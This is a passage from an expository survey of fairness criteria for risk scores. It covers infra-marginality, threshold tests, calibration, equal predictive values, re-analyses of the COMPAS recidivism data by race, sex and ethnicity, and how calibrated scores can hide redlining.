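Economists call this effect infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, and the risk of people just above it shows what standard the decision-maker applies. An average over everyone above the threshold includes people far above it, so it also depends on how risk is distributed in the group.

The effect undermines the outcome test, which looks for prejudice by comparing success rates across groups. In an example from *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016), white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10% chance will succeed in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test would indicate prejudice against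 black drivers, even though the officers applied the same 10% threshold to everyone.

The error can also hide prejudice or reverse its apparent direction. In another of their examples, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures could arise if officers search red drivers at a 30% chance of contraband and blue drivers at 35%, which is harsher on red drivers. They could also arise if the threshold for blue drivers is 25%, which is harsher on blue drivers, provided officers can more easily tell guilty blue drivers from innocent ones. Comparing search rates and success rates cannot distinguish the two cases.

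The similar success rates that Knowles and colleagues found in Maryland are therefore weak evidence about officers' standards unless the researchers' model of drivers' behaviour holds. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of bias on LinkedIn, makes the same point about hiring. The average performance of the people an employer hires from a group depends on the spread of qualifications in that group, which an auditor often can't observe.

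Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate the thresholds themselves. Their "threshold test" assumes that an officer forms an estimate of each driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches if it exceeds a threshold for the driver's race. A statistical model then finds the thresholds and distributions of risk that best fit the search and success rates of many police departments at once. They applied it to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014:

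| Drivers | Stops leading to a search | Searches finding contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The success rates for black and white drivers are only 3 points apart, but the estimated threshold for white drivers is about twice as high. In Raleigh the two tests gave opposite results. Searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers, 16% against 13%, so the outcome test suggested prejudice against white drivers. The threshold test estimated the threshold at 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests prejudice against black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think that black drivers in Raleigh may more often have had contraband in plain view, since stops of black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search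 based on something suspicious an officer had seen. A few nearly certain cases would raise the average success rate without changing the threshold for doubtful ones.

The estimated thresholds depend on the model, which assumes a particular family of curves for the distribution of risk and builds each distribution from one component for the driver's race and another for the department. Without such restrictions, the data could not separate the threshold from the distribution. The estimates were stable when the researchers let thresholds vary randomly from stop to stop, but they concede that it is hard to know for sure which test better describes what officers in Raleigh did. The theoretical criticism of the outcome test doesn't depend on the model. It has been influential but hasn't displaced the test, which *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) still counts among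 the most popular ways to detect discrimination. The paper also describes several attempts to repair the test.

An algorithm is easier to audit because its threshold is usually known. If a court flags everyone with a score of 5 or more, the auditor doesn't need to infer the threshold from PPVs. The auditor still needs to check whether a score of 5 represents the same risk in each group, and testing for equal calibration does this directly.

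### The case for one threshold

If PPVs and error rates both depend on how risk happens to be distributed, a designer might ignore them and simply hold everyone to the same standard of risk. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and three colleagues made the case for this in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They consider a court that detains defendants to prevent violent crime, and count each detention as costing as much as a fraction c of a violent crime. Detaining someone whose risk is p prevents p crimes on average and costs c, so the net benefit is

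p − c.

This is positive when p is greater than c and negative when it is less. The court therefore does best by detaining everyone whose risk is at least c, regardless of group. Any other rule would either release someone whose detention is worthwhile or detain someone whose detention is not.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that a court wishing to detain equal shares of each race, or to equalize false positive rates, does best with a separate threshold for each race. To measure the cost, they used the records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict violent reoffending, without race as an input, and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants:

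| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also had drawbacks. Under it, 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among those who did not commit a violent crime, the rates were 32% for black defendants and 14% for white defendants.

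The paper gives no estimate for equal PPVs, but the same argument applies, because a single threshold generally violates predictive parity too. In the invented example, a court that sets c at 0.5 loses a net benefit of 0.1 for each person with a risk of 0.6 whom it leaves unflagged, so leaving 20 such people in group B unflagged loses the equivalent of two prevented crimes.

There is also a legal argument against separate thresholds for each race, under which a court may release a black defendant but detain a white defendant who poses the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that American courts would subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of review under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A single threshold avoids the racial classification and satisfies a common idea of equality, that the same standard applies to everyone.

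The argument is strong if the score is the best available estimate of risk and detention does equal harm to everyone, but neither condition is guaranteed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that detaining the only caretaker of young children does more harm than detaining a defendant without children. They also note that their calculation counts only immediate effects. A lender that favours minority applicants may lose money at first, but could help to repair the effects of past underinvestment. A threshold applied to one applicant at a time is the wrong model for decisions about the make-up of a whole group, such as a university's selection of a varied class. A court can also keep a single threshold and reduce its harm by collecting better data or detaining fewer people of every race.

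### Calibration as a by-product of training

The case for one threshold depends on the score being well calibrated. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary machine learning often produces such a score without any attention to fairness. Standard learning methods minimize average error, and correcting a score's miscalibration for a group usually reduces that error.

Suppose two groups each have 100 people with a score of 0.5, and the outcome occurs for 60 of them in the first group and 40 in the second. The mean squared error for these people is 0.25. If the model instead gives those in the first group 0.6 and those in the second 0.4, the error falls to 0.24 and these scores are calibrated in both groups. A learning method designed only to reduce this error will therefore make the change if it has enough data and can distinguish the groups by their other characteristics.

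Liu and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let the calibration gap be the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate among members of the same group with that score. Let the excess error be the amount by which the score's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible score based on the same data and on group membership. Then

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess error).

The same bound applies to departures from sufficiency. If the excess error is 0.0001, the average gap is at most 4 percentage points. The guarantee is weaker for a small group, because mistakes about its members add little to the total error. For a group with share w of the population, the bound is 2 × √(excess error / w), which allows a gap of 20 points for a group of 1% at the same excess error.

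The excess error has three sources, each corresponding to a condition for calibration. The model may have too few examples to learn from, it may be too simple to represent the pattern in the data, or the data may lack information about group membership that would help predict the outcome. If a court removes race from its data, the score may still be calibrated if other variables contain the same information, but otherwise calibration is not assured.

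Liu and colleagues tested the theory on census records of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated by sex and by race, and leaving out the group variable made calibration only slightly worse. The scores were also close to calibrated for most groups defined by age, education, type of employer and hours of work, and for combinations of race and sex. More training examples further reduced the departure from sufficiency, but they did not close the gap in average scores between groups among people with the same outcome. As training becomes more accurate, scores move towards the best estimate of risk, and that estimate itself violates error rate balance when base rates differ and outcomes remain uncertain.

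A company that shows its score is calibrated by race therefore provides evidence that the score fits the data well for each race. This is valuable, but it needn't reflect any effort to be fair. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard of fairness only where one would expect unconstrained machine learning, given enough data, to be fair. Calibration will not reassure someone who thinks that even the best available prediction of arrest is an unfair basis for detention.

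Training also doesn't help in this way with labels. In the invented example, the score is already the true risk, so more data could not improve it, yet its PPVs still differ by 10 points. Predictive parity at a threshold usually requires deliberately changing the decision rule.

### Separate thresholds

The simplest change is to give each group its own threshold. Canetti and colleagues proved that this can equalize the PPVs whenever the same scores occur in every group, if the rule may also choose at random among people exactly at the threshold. The common PPV can be anything between the highest base rate and the highest score (42% to 90% in the invented example). Separate thresholds can't in general equalize the NPVs as well.

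If the groups have no scores in common, even equal PPVs may be impossible. For example, a score that gives everyone their group's base rate is calibrated within groups, but no rule based on that score can equalize the PPVs when base rates differ. Every flagged member of a group has the same score, so the group's PPV equals its base rate.

Canetti and colleagues were more troubled by what separate thresholds do when they work. They imagine a lender whose applicants come from an advantaged group with mostly high credit scores and a disadvantaged group with mostly low ones. At a common threshold, borrowers from the advantaged group repay more often. To equalize repayment rates, the lender has to set a stricter threshold for the disadvantaged group or a more lenient one for the advantaged group, which Canetti and colleagues call "blatantly unfair".

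In criminal justice a positive label is a burden rather than a benefit, but the disadvantaged group again does worse. When the same COMPAS threshold is used for both groups, a positive label is correct slightly more often for black defendants. Equalizing the PPVs therefore means labeling fewer white defendants or more black defendants, and Canetti and colleagues report that on the COMPAS data it produces a more lenient rule for white defendants.

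A county that began with one threshold for everyone would have to set a higher threshold for black defendants than for white ones to meet ProPublica's standard of equal false positive rates. Meeting Northpointe's standard exactly would require the opposite change.

### Leaving some cases undecided

As a remedy, Canetti and colleagues proposed letting the algorithm abstain. Each group gets two thresholds. The algorithm flags people above the upper one, clears people below the lower one, and passes everyone in between to another decision-maker, such as a parole board. They proved that some choice of thresholds always equalizes both the PPV and the NPV across groups among the people the algorithm classifies.

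In the invented example, the algorithm could decide every case in group A as before. In group B, it would flag the 5 people with a score of 0.9 and 5 of those with a score of 0.6, clear the 70 with a score of 0.2, and refer the other 20 to a judge. Both groups would then have a PPV of 75% and an NPV of 80% among the cases the algorithm decided. But if the judge applied the original threshold of 0.5, he or she would flag all 20, and the overall PPV in group B would return to 65%.

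A stronger version also equalizes the false positive and false negative rates. The algorithm leaves cases undecided until the remaining members of each group have the same distribution of scores, after which any common threshold gives both groups equal rates of every kind. In the example, it could keep 5 people with a score of 0.9, 20 with a score of 0.6 and 60 with a score of 0.2 in each group, leaving 15 people from each undecided. All 15 from group A would have a score of 0.9. The score is most informative about these people, and an algorithm that abstained only when unsure would have decided their cases first. Canetti and colleagues accept that leaving some high-confidence cases undecided seems unavoidable if all four rates are to be equal and the number of undecided cases is to stay low.

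When both groups have the same share of undecided cases, that share must equal the total variation distance between their score distributions, which measures how little the distributions overlap. Chouldechova's 2016 draft put this distance at 24.5% for the COMPAS deciles of black and white defendants, so the algorithm would leave about a quarter of each group undecided.

The impossibility theorems still apply to the whole process, including whatever happens to the undecided cases. The method is most attractive when a better but more expensive procedure is available, such as a full hearing or a second medical test. If the second procedure never made a mistake, the main drawback of abstaining would be the money and time it took. If it is no better than the algorithm, abstaining mostly moves the unfairness into the second procedure's decisions, which the algorithm's statistics don't include.

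### The best rule with equal predictive values

Later researchers looked for rules that decide every case and give each label the same meaning across groups. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), Baumann, Hannák and Heitz showed how to adjust decisions to satisfy sufficiency. According to Benger and Ligett, the 2022 analysis assumes that scores vary continuously and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. COMPAS has only ten scores. Benger and Ligett solved the problem for scores with a finite number of values, as long as they are calibrated within groups.

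Their method starts by finding every combination of PPV and false omission rate that a single group's scores allow. For any label,

base rate = share flagged × PPV + share not flagged × false omission rate.

On a chart with the PPV on the horizontal axis and the false omission rate on the vertical axis, this equation puts all labels that flag the same share of people on one straight line. The line starts where both rates equal the base rate, which means the label carries no information. Farther along the line, the PPV is higher and the false omission rate is lower, so the label is better on both measures.

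The best label on each line comes from flagging people from the highest score down until the required share is reached, with a lottery among people at the last score if there are too many. As the share varies, these best labels trace a curve that bounds what Benger and Ligett call the feasible region. Any point inside the region is also attainable, by following the best rule for some people and flagging others by lottery regardless of their score.

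In the invented example, ordinary thresholds give these points on the two curves:

| Who is flagged | Group A: PPV | Group A: false omission rate | Group B: PPV | Group B: false omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.9 only | 90% | 30% | 90% | 31% |
| Score of 0.6 or more | 75% | 20% | 65% | 20% |

A label satisfies sufficiency only if both groups have the same PPV and the same false omission rate, so this pair of values must lie in both groups' feasible regions. Benger and Ligett proved that the pair with the smallest expected loss lies on the boundary of the regions' overlap. Their algorithm follows this boundary piece by piece, and on each piece it only needs to solve a quadratic equation and check the endpoints.

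If the two invented groups are equally large and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rates the groups can share are a PPV of 65% and a false omission rate of 20%. Group B reaches them with the ordinary threshold of 0.5. Group A could do better, so its PPV has to be lowered to match. To do this, the court must flag the same 40 people in group A as before, plus about 9 of the 60 people with a risk of only 0.2, chosen by lottery. Overall accuracy falls from 76.8% to 74.1%.

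The advantage of this solution over raising group B's PPV to 75% is that it also keeps the false omission rates equal. But it does this by putting the higher-risk label on people whom nobody considers high-risk, in the group that already has more people with the label.

### Results on credit, COMPAS and income data

Benger and Ligett applied the method to three datasets. The first contains FICO credit scores, where a positive label predicts that an applicant will repay. The second is the Broward COMPAS data. The third is census survey data on Californians, where a model predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000. On each dataset, they compared the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency with an ordinary rule, which gives a positive label to everyone with at least a 50% chance of the outcome.

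| Data and rule | PPV | False omission rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, ordinary (white / black) | 91% / 79% | 20% / 13% | 88.2% |
| FICO, equal predictive values | 91% | 23% | 86.8% |
| COMPAS, ordinary (white / black) | 66% / 68% | 33% / 36% | 66.3% |
| COMPAS, equal predictive values | 64% | 33% | 65.6% |
| Income, ordinary (men / women) | 80% / 76% | 17% / 14% | 81.9% |
| Income, equal predictive values | 78% | 15% | 81.7% |

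Accuracy falls by at most 1.4 percentage points. The COMPAS figures describe an idealized score, because Benger and Ligett gave each decile the combined arrest rate of black and white defendants and treated it as correct for both groups. The income experiment is more realistic. They trained a model, calibrated its scores separately for men and women, and measured the results on people the model had not seen, repeating the process 100 times. The average gap between the PPVs fell from 3.6 points to 0.5, and the average gap between the false omission rates fell from 3.3 points to 0.4.

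These gaps remain because calibration on real data is never exact. Benger and Ligett proved that if no score is wrong by more than some amount in either group, the gap in each predictive value is at most twice that amount. In the income data, the gaps typically stayed below one point even with only a tenth of the calibration data.

In the table, the PPV for black credit applicants rises from 79% to 91%, which a lender can achieve only with a stricter cutoff. Fewer black applicants then get loans, and the share of refused black applicants who would have repaid rises from 13% to 23%. Canetti and colleagues were worried about this outcome.

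With COMPAS, the most accurate rule with equal predictive values flags every black defendant who scores 5 or more. For white defendants, the rule is closest to a threshold of 6. The ordinary rule, which uses a common threshold, does not flag people who score 5, because fewer than half of them are arrested again. A county that adopted the new rule would therefore flag more black defendants as higher-risk than it would under the ordinary one.

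Another point on the boundary is the rule that comes closest to error rate balance while satisfying sufficiency. On the COMPAS data, it has a PPV of 68% and a false omission rate of 36%. It treats black defendants as the ordinary rule does but labels fewer white defendants high-risk. Its accuracy is 65.3%, so the two rules are about equally accurate. Compared with a common threshold, both treat white defendants more leniently relative to black defendants.

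### Lotteries and group-specific rules

A lottery among people with the same score is a mild form of randomness. If a programme has room for half of the people at the threshold, a lottery may be the fairest way to choose them, and a more finely graded score would leave fewer people tied. But the rules in Benger and Ligett's results need more randomness than this. In both the FICO and COMPAS data, the best common point lies inside the white group's feasible region, where no threshold can reach it, even with a lottery at the threshold. The FICO data have 200 score levels, so coarse scores are not the cause.

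A rule that reaches such a point must sometimes give a positive label to one person and deny it to someone in the same group with a higher score. A lender would refuse some white applicants who are more likely to repay than other white applicants it accepts, only so that its approvals and refusals mean the same thing for white and black applicants. Those refused could fairly complain that the lender ignored relevant information, even if it replaced the lottery with a fixed rule.

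Another objection is that these rules use a person's race to produce the label, so they face the legal difficulty that Corbett-Davies and colleagues described. They also fit poorly with the usual reason for wanting calibration, which is that an official should be able to interpret a prediction without considering race. An official can interpret the finished label this way, but only because the algorithm has already treated people with the same score differently by race.

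A rule can satisfy sufficiency for several groups only if all their feasible regions overlap, and Benger and Ligett expect such overlap to be less common as the number of groups grows. They suggest that when the regions do not overlap, designers may have to accept small differences in predictive values between groups.

Even with two groups, a small difference may be better than exact predictive parity. The case for exact parity is strongest when an official sees only the label and has no other way to interpret it. An official who sees a calibrated score has the information that the label discards. In the invented example, a judge who sees a score of 0.6 knows that the defendant has a 60% chance of a new arrest, in either group. The judge would learn nothing more about the defendant's risk from knowing that flagged people in one group have a higher average risk.

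## 2018 to 2021: did COMPAS meet the criterion?

Most of the adjusted decision rules start from a score that is calibrated in every group. In 2016, Northpointe and several academics reported that COMPAS was close to calibrated for black and white defendants. Researchers later checked this against the Broward records and extended the comparison to women and Hispanic defendants. They first found a mistake in the sample that nearly everyone had been using.

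### A mistake in the two-year sample

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS screening. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The two-year file still contained 998 such people, and all of them had a new arrest.

ProPublica kept everyone it could observe for two years, but it also mistakenly kept people it had observed for less time if they had a new arrest. For example, someone screened in September 2014 and arrested again in January 2015 would be in the file, but someone screened the same month with no new arrest by the end of March 2016 would not. As a result, the file had 44% more recidivists than it should have had, which raised the recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

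Barenstein corrected ProPublica's file by dropping everyone screened after 1 April 2014. Moving the cutoff back to mid-January hardly changed the recidivism rate. A survival analysis of the full data, which follows each person for as long as their records run, gave a two-year rate of 34%, much closer to the corrected rate than to ProPublica's.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
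|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| NPV | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| FPR | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The mistake added only people with a new arrest, so it could not change the FPR. The FNR barely changed, because the added recidivists were about as likely as the others to have the higher-risk label (62% compared with 63%). The predictive values did change, because they depend on the base rate.

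ProPublica's mistake therefore left its own evidence of bias intact but distorted the figures that Northpointe relied on. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had all used the same file without noticing the mistake. In the corrected data, defendants labeled higher-risk were rearrested less often than either side had thought. Slightly more than half of the white defendants with that label had no new arrest within two years. The base rates still differ by 13 percentage points, so the impossibility results still apply.

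### Black and white defendants

The correction also widened the gap in PPV, mainly because it removed a third of white recidivists but only 29% of black recidivists. The table gives the gaps at a threshold of 5, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from Barenstein's counts.

| Gap | ProPublica's sample | Corrected sample |
|---|---|---|
| PPV (higher for black defendants) | 3.8 points (0.0 to 7.7) | 6.0 points (1.6 to 10.4) |
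| NPV (higher for white defendants) | 6.1 points (2.9 to 9.4) | 5.9 points (2.7 to 9.0) |

Whether gaps of this size amount to parity depends on how one tests for it. The usual significance test assumes that the true PPVs are equal and asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The answer depends on the standard error of the gap, which is

√[PPV₁(1 − PPV₁)/n₁ + PPV₂(1 − PPV₂)/n₂],

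where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people with the higher-risk label in each group. In ProPublica's sample these were 2,174 and 854, and the standard error is 2.0 points. A gap of 3.8 points is just under two standard errors, for a p-value of 0.050. With half as many defendants, the same gap would have a p-value of about 0.17, and an analyst might report that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. With four times as many, the p-value would be below 0.001. A small study will thus tend to find parity whether or not it exists.

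At a threshold of 8, Flores and colleagues found PPVs of 75% for black defendants and 73% for white defendants. That looks closer to parity than the result at a threshold of 5, but only about 230 white defendants in their sample scored 8 or higher, so the true gap (black minus white) could be anywhere from about −4 to 8 points.

The evidence for individual deciles is even weaker. Chouldechova plotted the arrest rate at each decile with 95% intervals and judged COMPAS "(approximately) well-calibrated". But deciles 5 to 10 contain on average only about 360 black and 140 white defendants each, so a gap at one decile has to be nearly 10 points to be statistically significant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reported rates of 60% and 61% at decile 7, which are close but can't establish that the true rates are within a point of each other.

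An analyst can instead fix a tolerance and ask whether the gap is small enough. One way is to compare the observed values directly, as the 80% rule does. A stricter way is to require the whole confidence interval to lie within the tolerance. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims parity, so a small sample no longer helps the claim. The verdict on COMPAS changes with the rule and with the sample:

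| Rule | ProPublica's sample | Corrected sample |
|---|---|---|
| No significant gap in PPV (5% level) | Pass, barely | Fail (p = 0.008) |
| No significant gap in NPV (5% level) | Fail | Fail |
| Ratio of PPVs at least 80% | Pass (94%) | Pass (89%) |
| Ratio of false omission rates at least 80% | Pass (82%) | Fail (79%) |
| Interval for the PPV gap within 10 points | Pass | Fail, barely |
| Interval for the PPV gap within 5 points | Fail | Fail |

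ProPublica's survival model covers more than 10,000 defendants and avoids the sampling mistake because it doesn't require two years of follow-up. In this model too, black defendants were rearrested at a higher rate than white defendants in all three risk categories, by 9% to 32%. Only the largest gap, in the low-risk category, is clearly larger than chance would explain.

Overall, COMPAS was close to equal calibration by race but did not exactly satisfy predictive parity. The gaps are in the direction that Camp's results predict for an equally calibrated score.

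### Women and men

The criterion fails much more clearly by sex. In 2016, ProPublica had mentioned in passing that 47.5% of high-risk women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of high-risk men. Downey, in *Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out the full set of rates from ProPublica's two-year file, at the usual threshold of 5:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 5,819 | 1,395 |
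| Base rate | 47% | 36% |
| FPR | 32% | 32% |
| FNR | 37% | 39% |
| PPV | 64% | 51% |
| NPV | 67% | 76% |

COMPAS had similar predictive values across racial groups but very different error rates. The reverse was true for men and women, so COMPAS treated them almost equally by ProPublica's standard, which compares error rates, but was too harsh on women by Northpointe's, which compares predictive values.

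The PPV gap between men and women is 12 points, with an interval of about 8 to 17, so chance can't explain it. The threshold doesn't explain it either, since women had a lower rate of new charges than men at every score. Downey estimates that a woman's score was 1 to 2 points higher than that of a man with the same risk. These figures come from the uncorrected file, but Barenstein redrew an earlier chart of arrest rates by score and sex and found that the correction lowered the rates without changing the pattern. The ratio of the two PPVs is 81%, so COMPAS would still pass the 80% rule, but a tolerance that accepts a gap this large is too loose to be much use.

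Downey also calculated the thresholds that would give the labels the same meaning for both sexes. They would be about 4.4 for men and 7.8 for women, if one interpolates between whole scores and counts people at or above the threshold. The FPR would then be 39% for men and 9% for women, and 74% of women with a new charge would not get the label, compared with 31% of such men.

For an official who sees the whole score, a less drastic remedy is a separate conversion table for women. COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each sex, so such a table could make a given score mean the same thing for women and men. Northpointe offered a version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it, so the failure by sex is partly due to how the county used the product. Fixing it means treating a man and a woman with identical answers differently, although many people expect a fair score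 to treat them the same.

### Hispanic defendants

Most studies of the Broward data compared only black and white defendants. Hamilton's *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) compared Hispanic defendants with all others, using 6,172 people for general recidivism and 4,020 for violent recidivism. Hispanic defendants had lower average scores and fewer prior offences. Their recidivism rate was 20% lower than other defendants', and their violent recidivism rate was 41% lower.

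COMPAS scores had a different meaning for Hispanic defendants. In the high-risk category, 57% of them had a new arrest, compared with 75% of other defendants. Their rate was hardly higher in the high-risk category than in the medium one, so an official could learn almost nothing about a Hispanic defendant's risk from which of the two categories they were in.

Hamilton then ran the kind of regression psychologists use to test exams for bias. For general recidivism, adding ethnicity to the decile score made no significant difference (p = 0.38), but the interaction between ethnicity and score was significant (p = 0.015), with arrests rising less steeply with the score among Hispanic defendants. Testing only for an overall shift between the groups would have missed this, because the overprediction is concentrated at the top of the scale, where a score does the most harm.

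The pattern reversed for violent recidivism. The slopes did not differ significantly, but Hispanic defendants had fewer violent arrests than their scores predicted (p = 0.04). In the medium category, 8% of Hispanic defendants had a violent arrest, compared with 27% of other defendants. The results held when Hamilton controlled for gender, age and prior counts.

The finding is probably real, but its size is uncertain. By ProPublica's counts, at most 894 people in the larger sample were neither black nor white. Applying Hamilton's rates to that number gives fewer than 100 Hispanic defendants in the high-risk category, so the figure of 57% could be off by 10 points or more in either direction. Small numbers probably also explain why the violent arrest rate for Hispanic defendants was zero at deciles 7 and 10 but much higher at 8 and 9.

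Hamilton concludes that nobody has to choose between ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards here, because COMPAS performed worse for Hispanic defendants on both the PPV and the true positive rate. But the two results indicate different kinds of harm. A low PPV means that the label exaggerates a person's risk, while a low true positive rate means that more of the people who go on to be arrested escape the label. At the high threshold, COMPAS flagged only 14% of the Hispanic defendants with a new arrest. The claim that the scores harmed Hispanic defendants therefore depends on the PPV, which is Northpointe's own measure. Hamilton attributes the difference to cultural factors that COMPAS leaves out, but does not test that explanation.

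### Age, criminal history and a secret formula

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the formula COMPAS uses to calculate scores. According to Northpointe's documentation, the raw score is a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as criminal involvement and education. Only the two ages can lower it. People with no record whose first arrest is the current one should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age, and these scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

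The lowest COMPAS general recidivism score at each age fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. Rudin and colleagues subtracted this age-based minimum from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of it. Adding race to their most accurate model reduced the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

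This conflicts with ProPublica's finding that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for such factors. Rudin and colleagues say ProPublica wrongly assumed that the score changes with age in a straight line, but its published model uses three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. These bands are also a crude adjustment, because the middle one treats 27 and 33, the median ages of black and white defendants respectively, as the same. Some of the apparent effect of race could therefore be an effect of age.

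Rudin and colleagues tested a rule based only on age, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. Its FPR was about 10 points higher for black defendants, and its FNR was about 10 points higher for white defendants. COMPAS had larger gaps, but the age rule produced the same pattern, and anyone can see that it doesn't use race. Unequal error rates are therefore poor evidence that a formula uses race or close substitutes for it. They may still be a reason to object to the formula's effects and to the use of age.

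Because the criterion compares group averages, it also can't reveal errors in individual scores. Rudin and colleagues list people with long records of serious charges and very low scores for violence, including one with 40 prior charges and the lowest possible score. They suspect data entry errors. COMPAS uses 137 inputs, so if staff get 1% of them wrong, about three-quarters of defendants will have at least one error on their form. The score could still pass a test of equal calibration. If mistakes are equally common in both groups, they bring the arrest rates for high and low scores closer together in each group, and the rates at each score can remain equal between groups.

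Because the COMPAS formula is secret, a defendant who finds an error in their form may be unable to show that it affected their score. This happened to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whom a parole board refused to release. Rudin and colleagues argue for published formulas for this reason, and note that simple rules based on age and past crimes predict recidivism about as accurately as COMPAS.

### The data as a benchmark

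*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes ProPublica's data as material compiled for an external audit of one product, COMPAS. Computer scientists made it a standard dataset for testing new fairness methods. Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that it is badly suited to this purpose.

Several of their objections apply directly to predictive parity. The threshold of 5 is arbitrary, and the PPV depends on it. The follow-up period differs between people with and without a new arrest. It also runs past the end of many defendants' cases, although Broward used the scores for pretrial decisions. People can be arrested again only if they are free, so the outcomes reflect earlier release decisions. If judges release black and white defendants by different standards, the people used to calculate the two PPVs are not comparable samples of all defendants who scored 5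 or higher.

The group labels are uncertain too. Officers record a defendant's race, and Bao and colleagues cite a study that found these records inconsistent for everyone except people recorded as black. The file also treats "Hispanic" as a race, so nobody can be recorded as both white and Hispanic. Some defendants recorded as white might have been recorded as Hispanic by a different officer. This makes both Hamilton's comparison and the comparison between black and white defendants less reliable.

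Bao and colleagues attribute the file's popularity to the habits of machine-learning research. Authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment during peer review, and reviewers expect a comparison with earlier papers. In some experiments, researchers treat a high-risk prediction as the desirable result for a defendant only because the file codes it as "positive". Equalizing PPVs on these data shows that a method's arithmetic works, but not that the method would make any court fairer. Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations for researchers who only need a test case, and collaboration with criminal justice specialists for those who want to draw conclusions about courts.

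*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism and acknowledges that the COMPAS file has no reliable ground truth. It still reports results on COMPAS because the earlier method it sets out to improve used the same data.

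## 2018 to 2026: scores that pass the test and still mislead

If a better version of COMPAS were equally calibrated for every group in the Broward records, the county still wouldn't know whether the score ignored information that separates low-risk from high-risk people, or whether arrest was the right outcome to predict. Either failure can seriously harm a group without affecting calibration. A method called multicalibration partly remedies the problem of ignored information, but it can't correct a badly chosen outcome.

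### Coarse scores and redlining

If half the members of a group have a 10% risk of being rearrested and half have a 50% risk, a score of 0.3 for all of them is calibrated, because 30% of them will be rearrested. But a court that detains everyone with a score of 0.25 or more will detain the whole group, including the half with a 10% risk. If the threshold is 0.35, the court will release the whole group, including the half with a 50% risk.

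In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain how a bank could use calibrated scores to discriminate. Within each postal district, black and white applicants default about equally often, but black applicants tend to live in districts with more defaults. A bank that wants to turn them away can estimate risk from the district alone, ignoring all other information, such as income and credit history. Its estimates are calibrated for both races, and the bank can use them to justify refusing nearly all black applicants. The strategy closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying people loans because of their neighbourhood.

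The bank would pass the test completely, as an invented example shows. Every applicant in the north of a city has a 10% risk of default. In the south, half the applicants have a 10% risk and half have a 50% risk, so the average is 30%. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%. Eighty of 100 black applicants live in the south, compared with 20 of 100 white applicants.

| | District only: black | District only: white | Individual records: black | Individual records: white |
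|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, out of 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Default rate among those refused | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Default rate among those accepted | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Refused, among those who would repay | 76% | 16% | 27% | 6% |

Both rules satisfy calibration within groups, predictive parity and equal NPVs, but the district rule refuses 40 black applicants who are as likely to repay as anyone the bank accepts. An auditor couldn't identify the district rule from the gap in false positive rates either, because under both rules, black applicants who would repay are more than four times as likely as white ones to be refused. The rules do differ in the default rate among refused applicants, which is lower under the district rule for both races. But an auditor can't know that a better rule was possible without seeing the individual records that the bank ignored.

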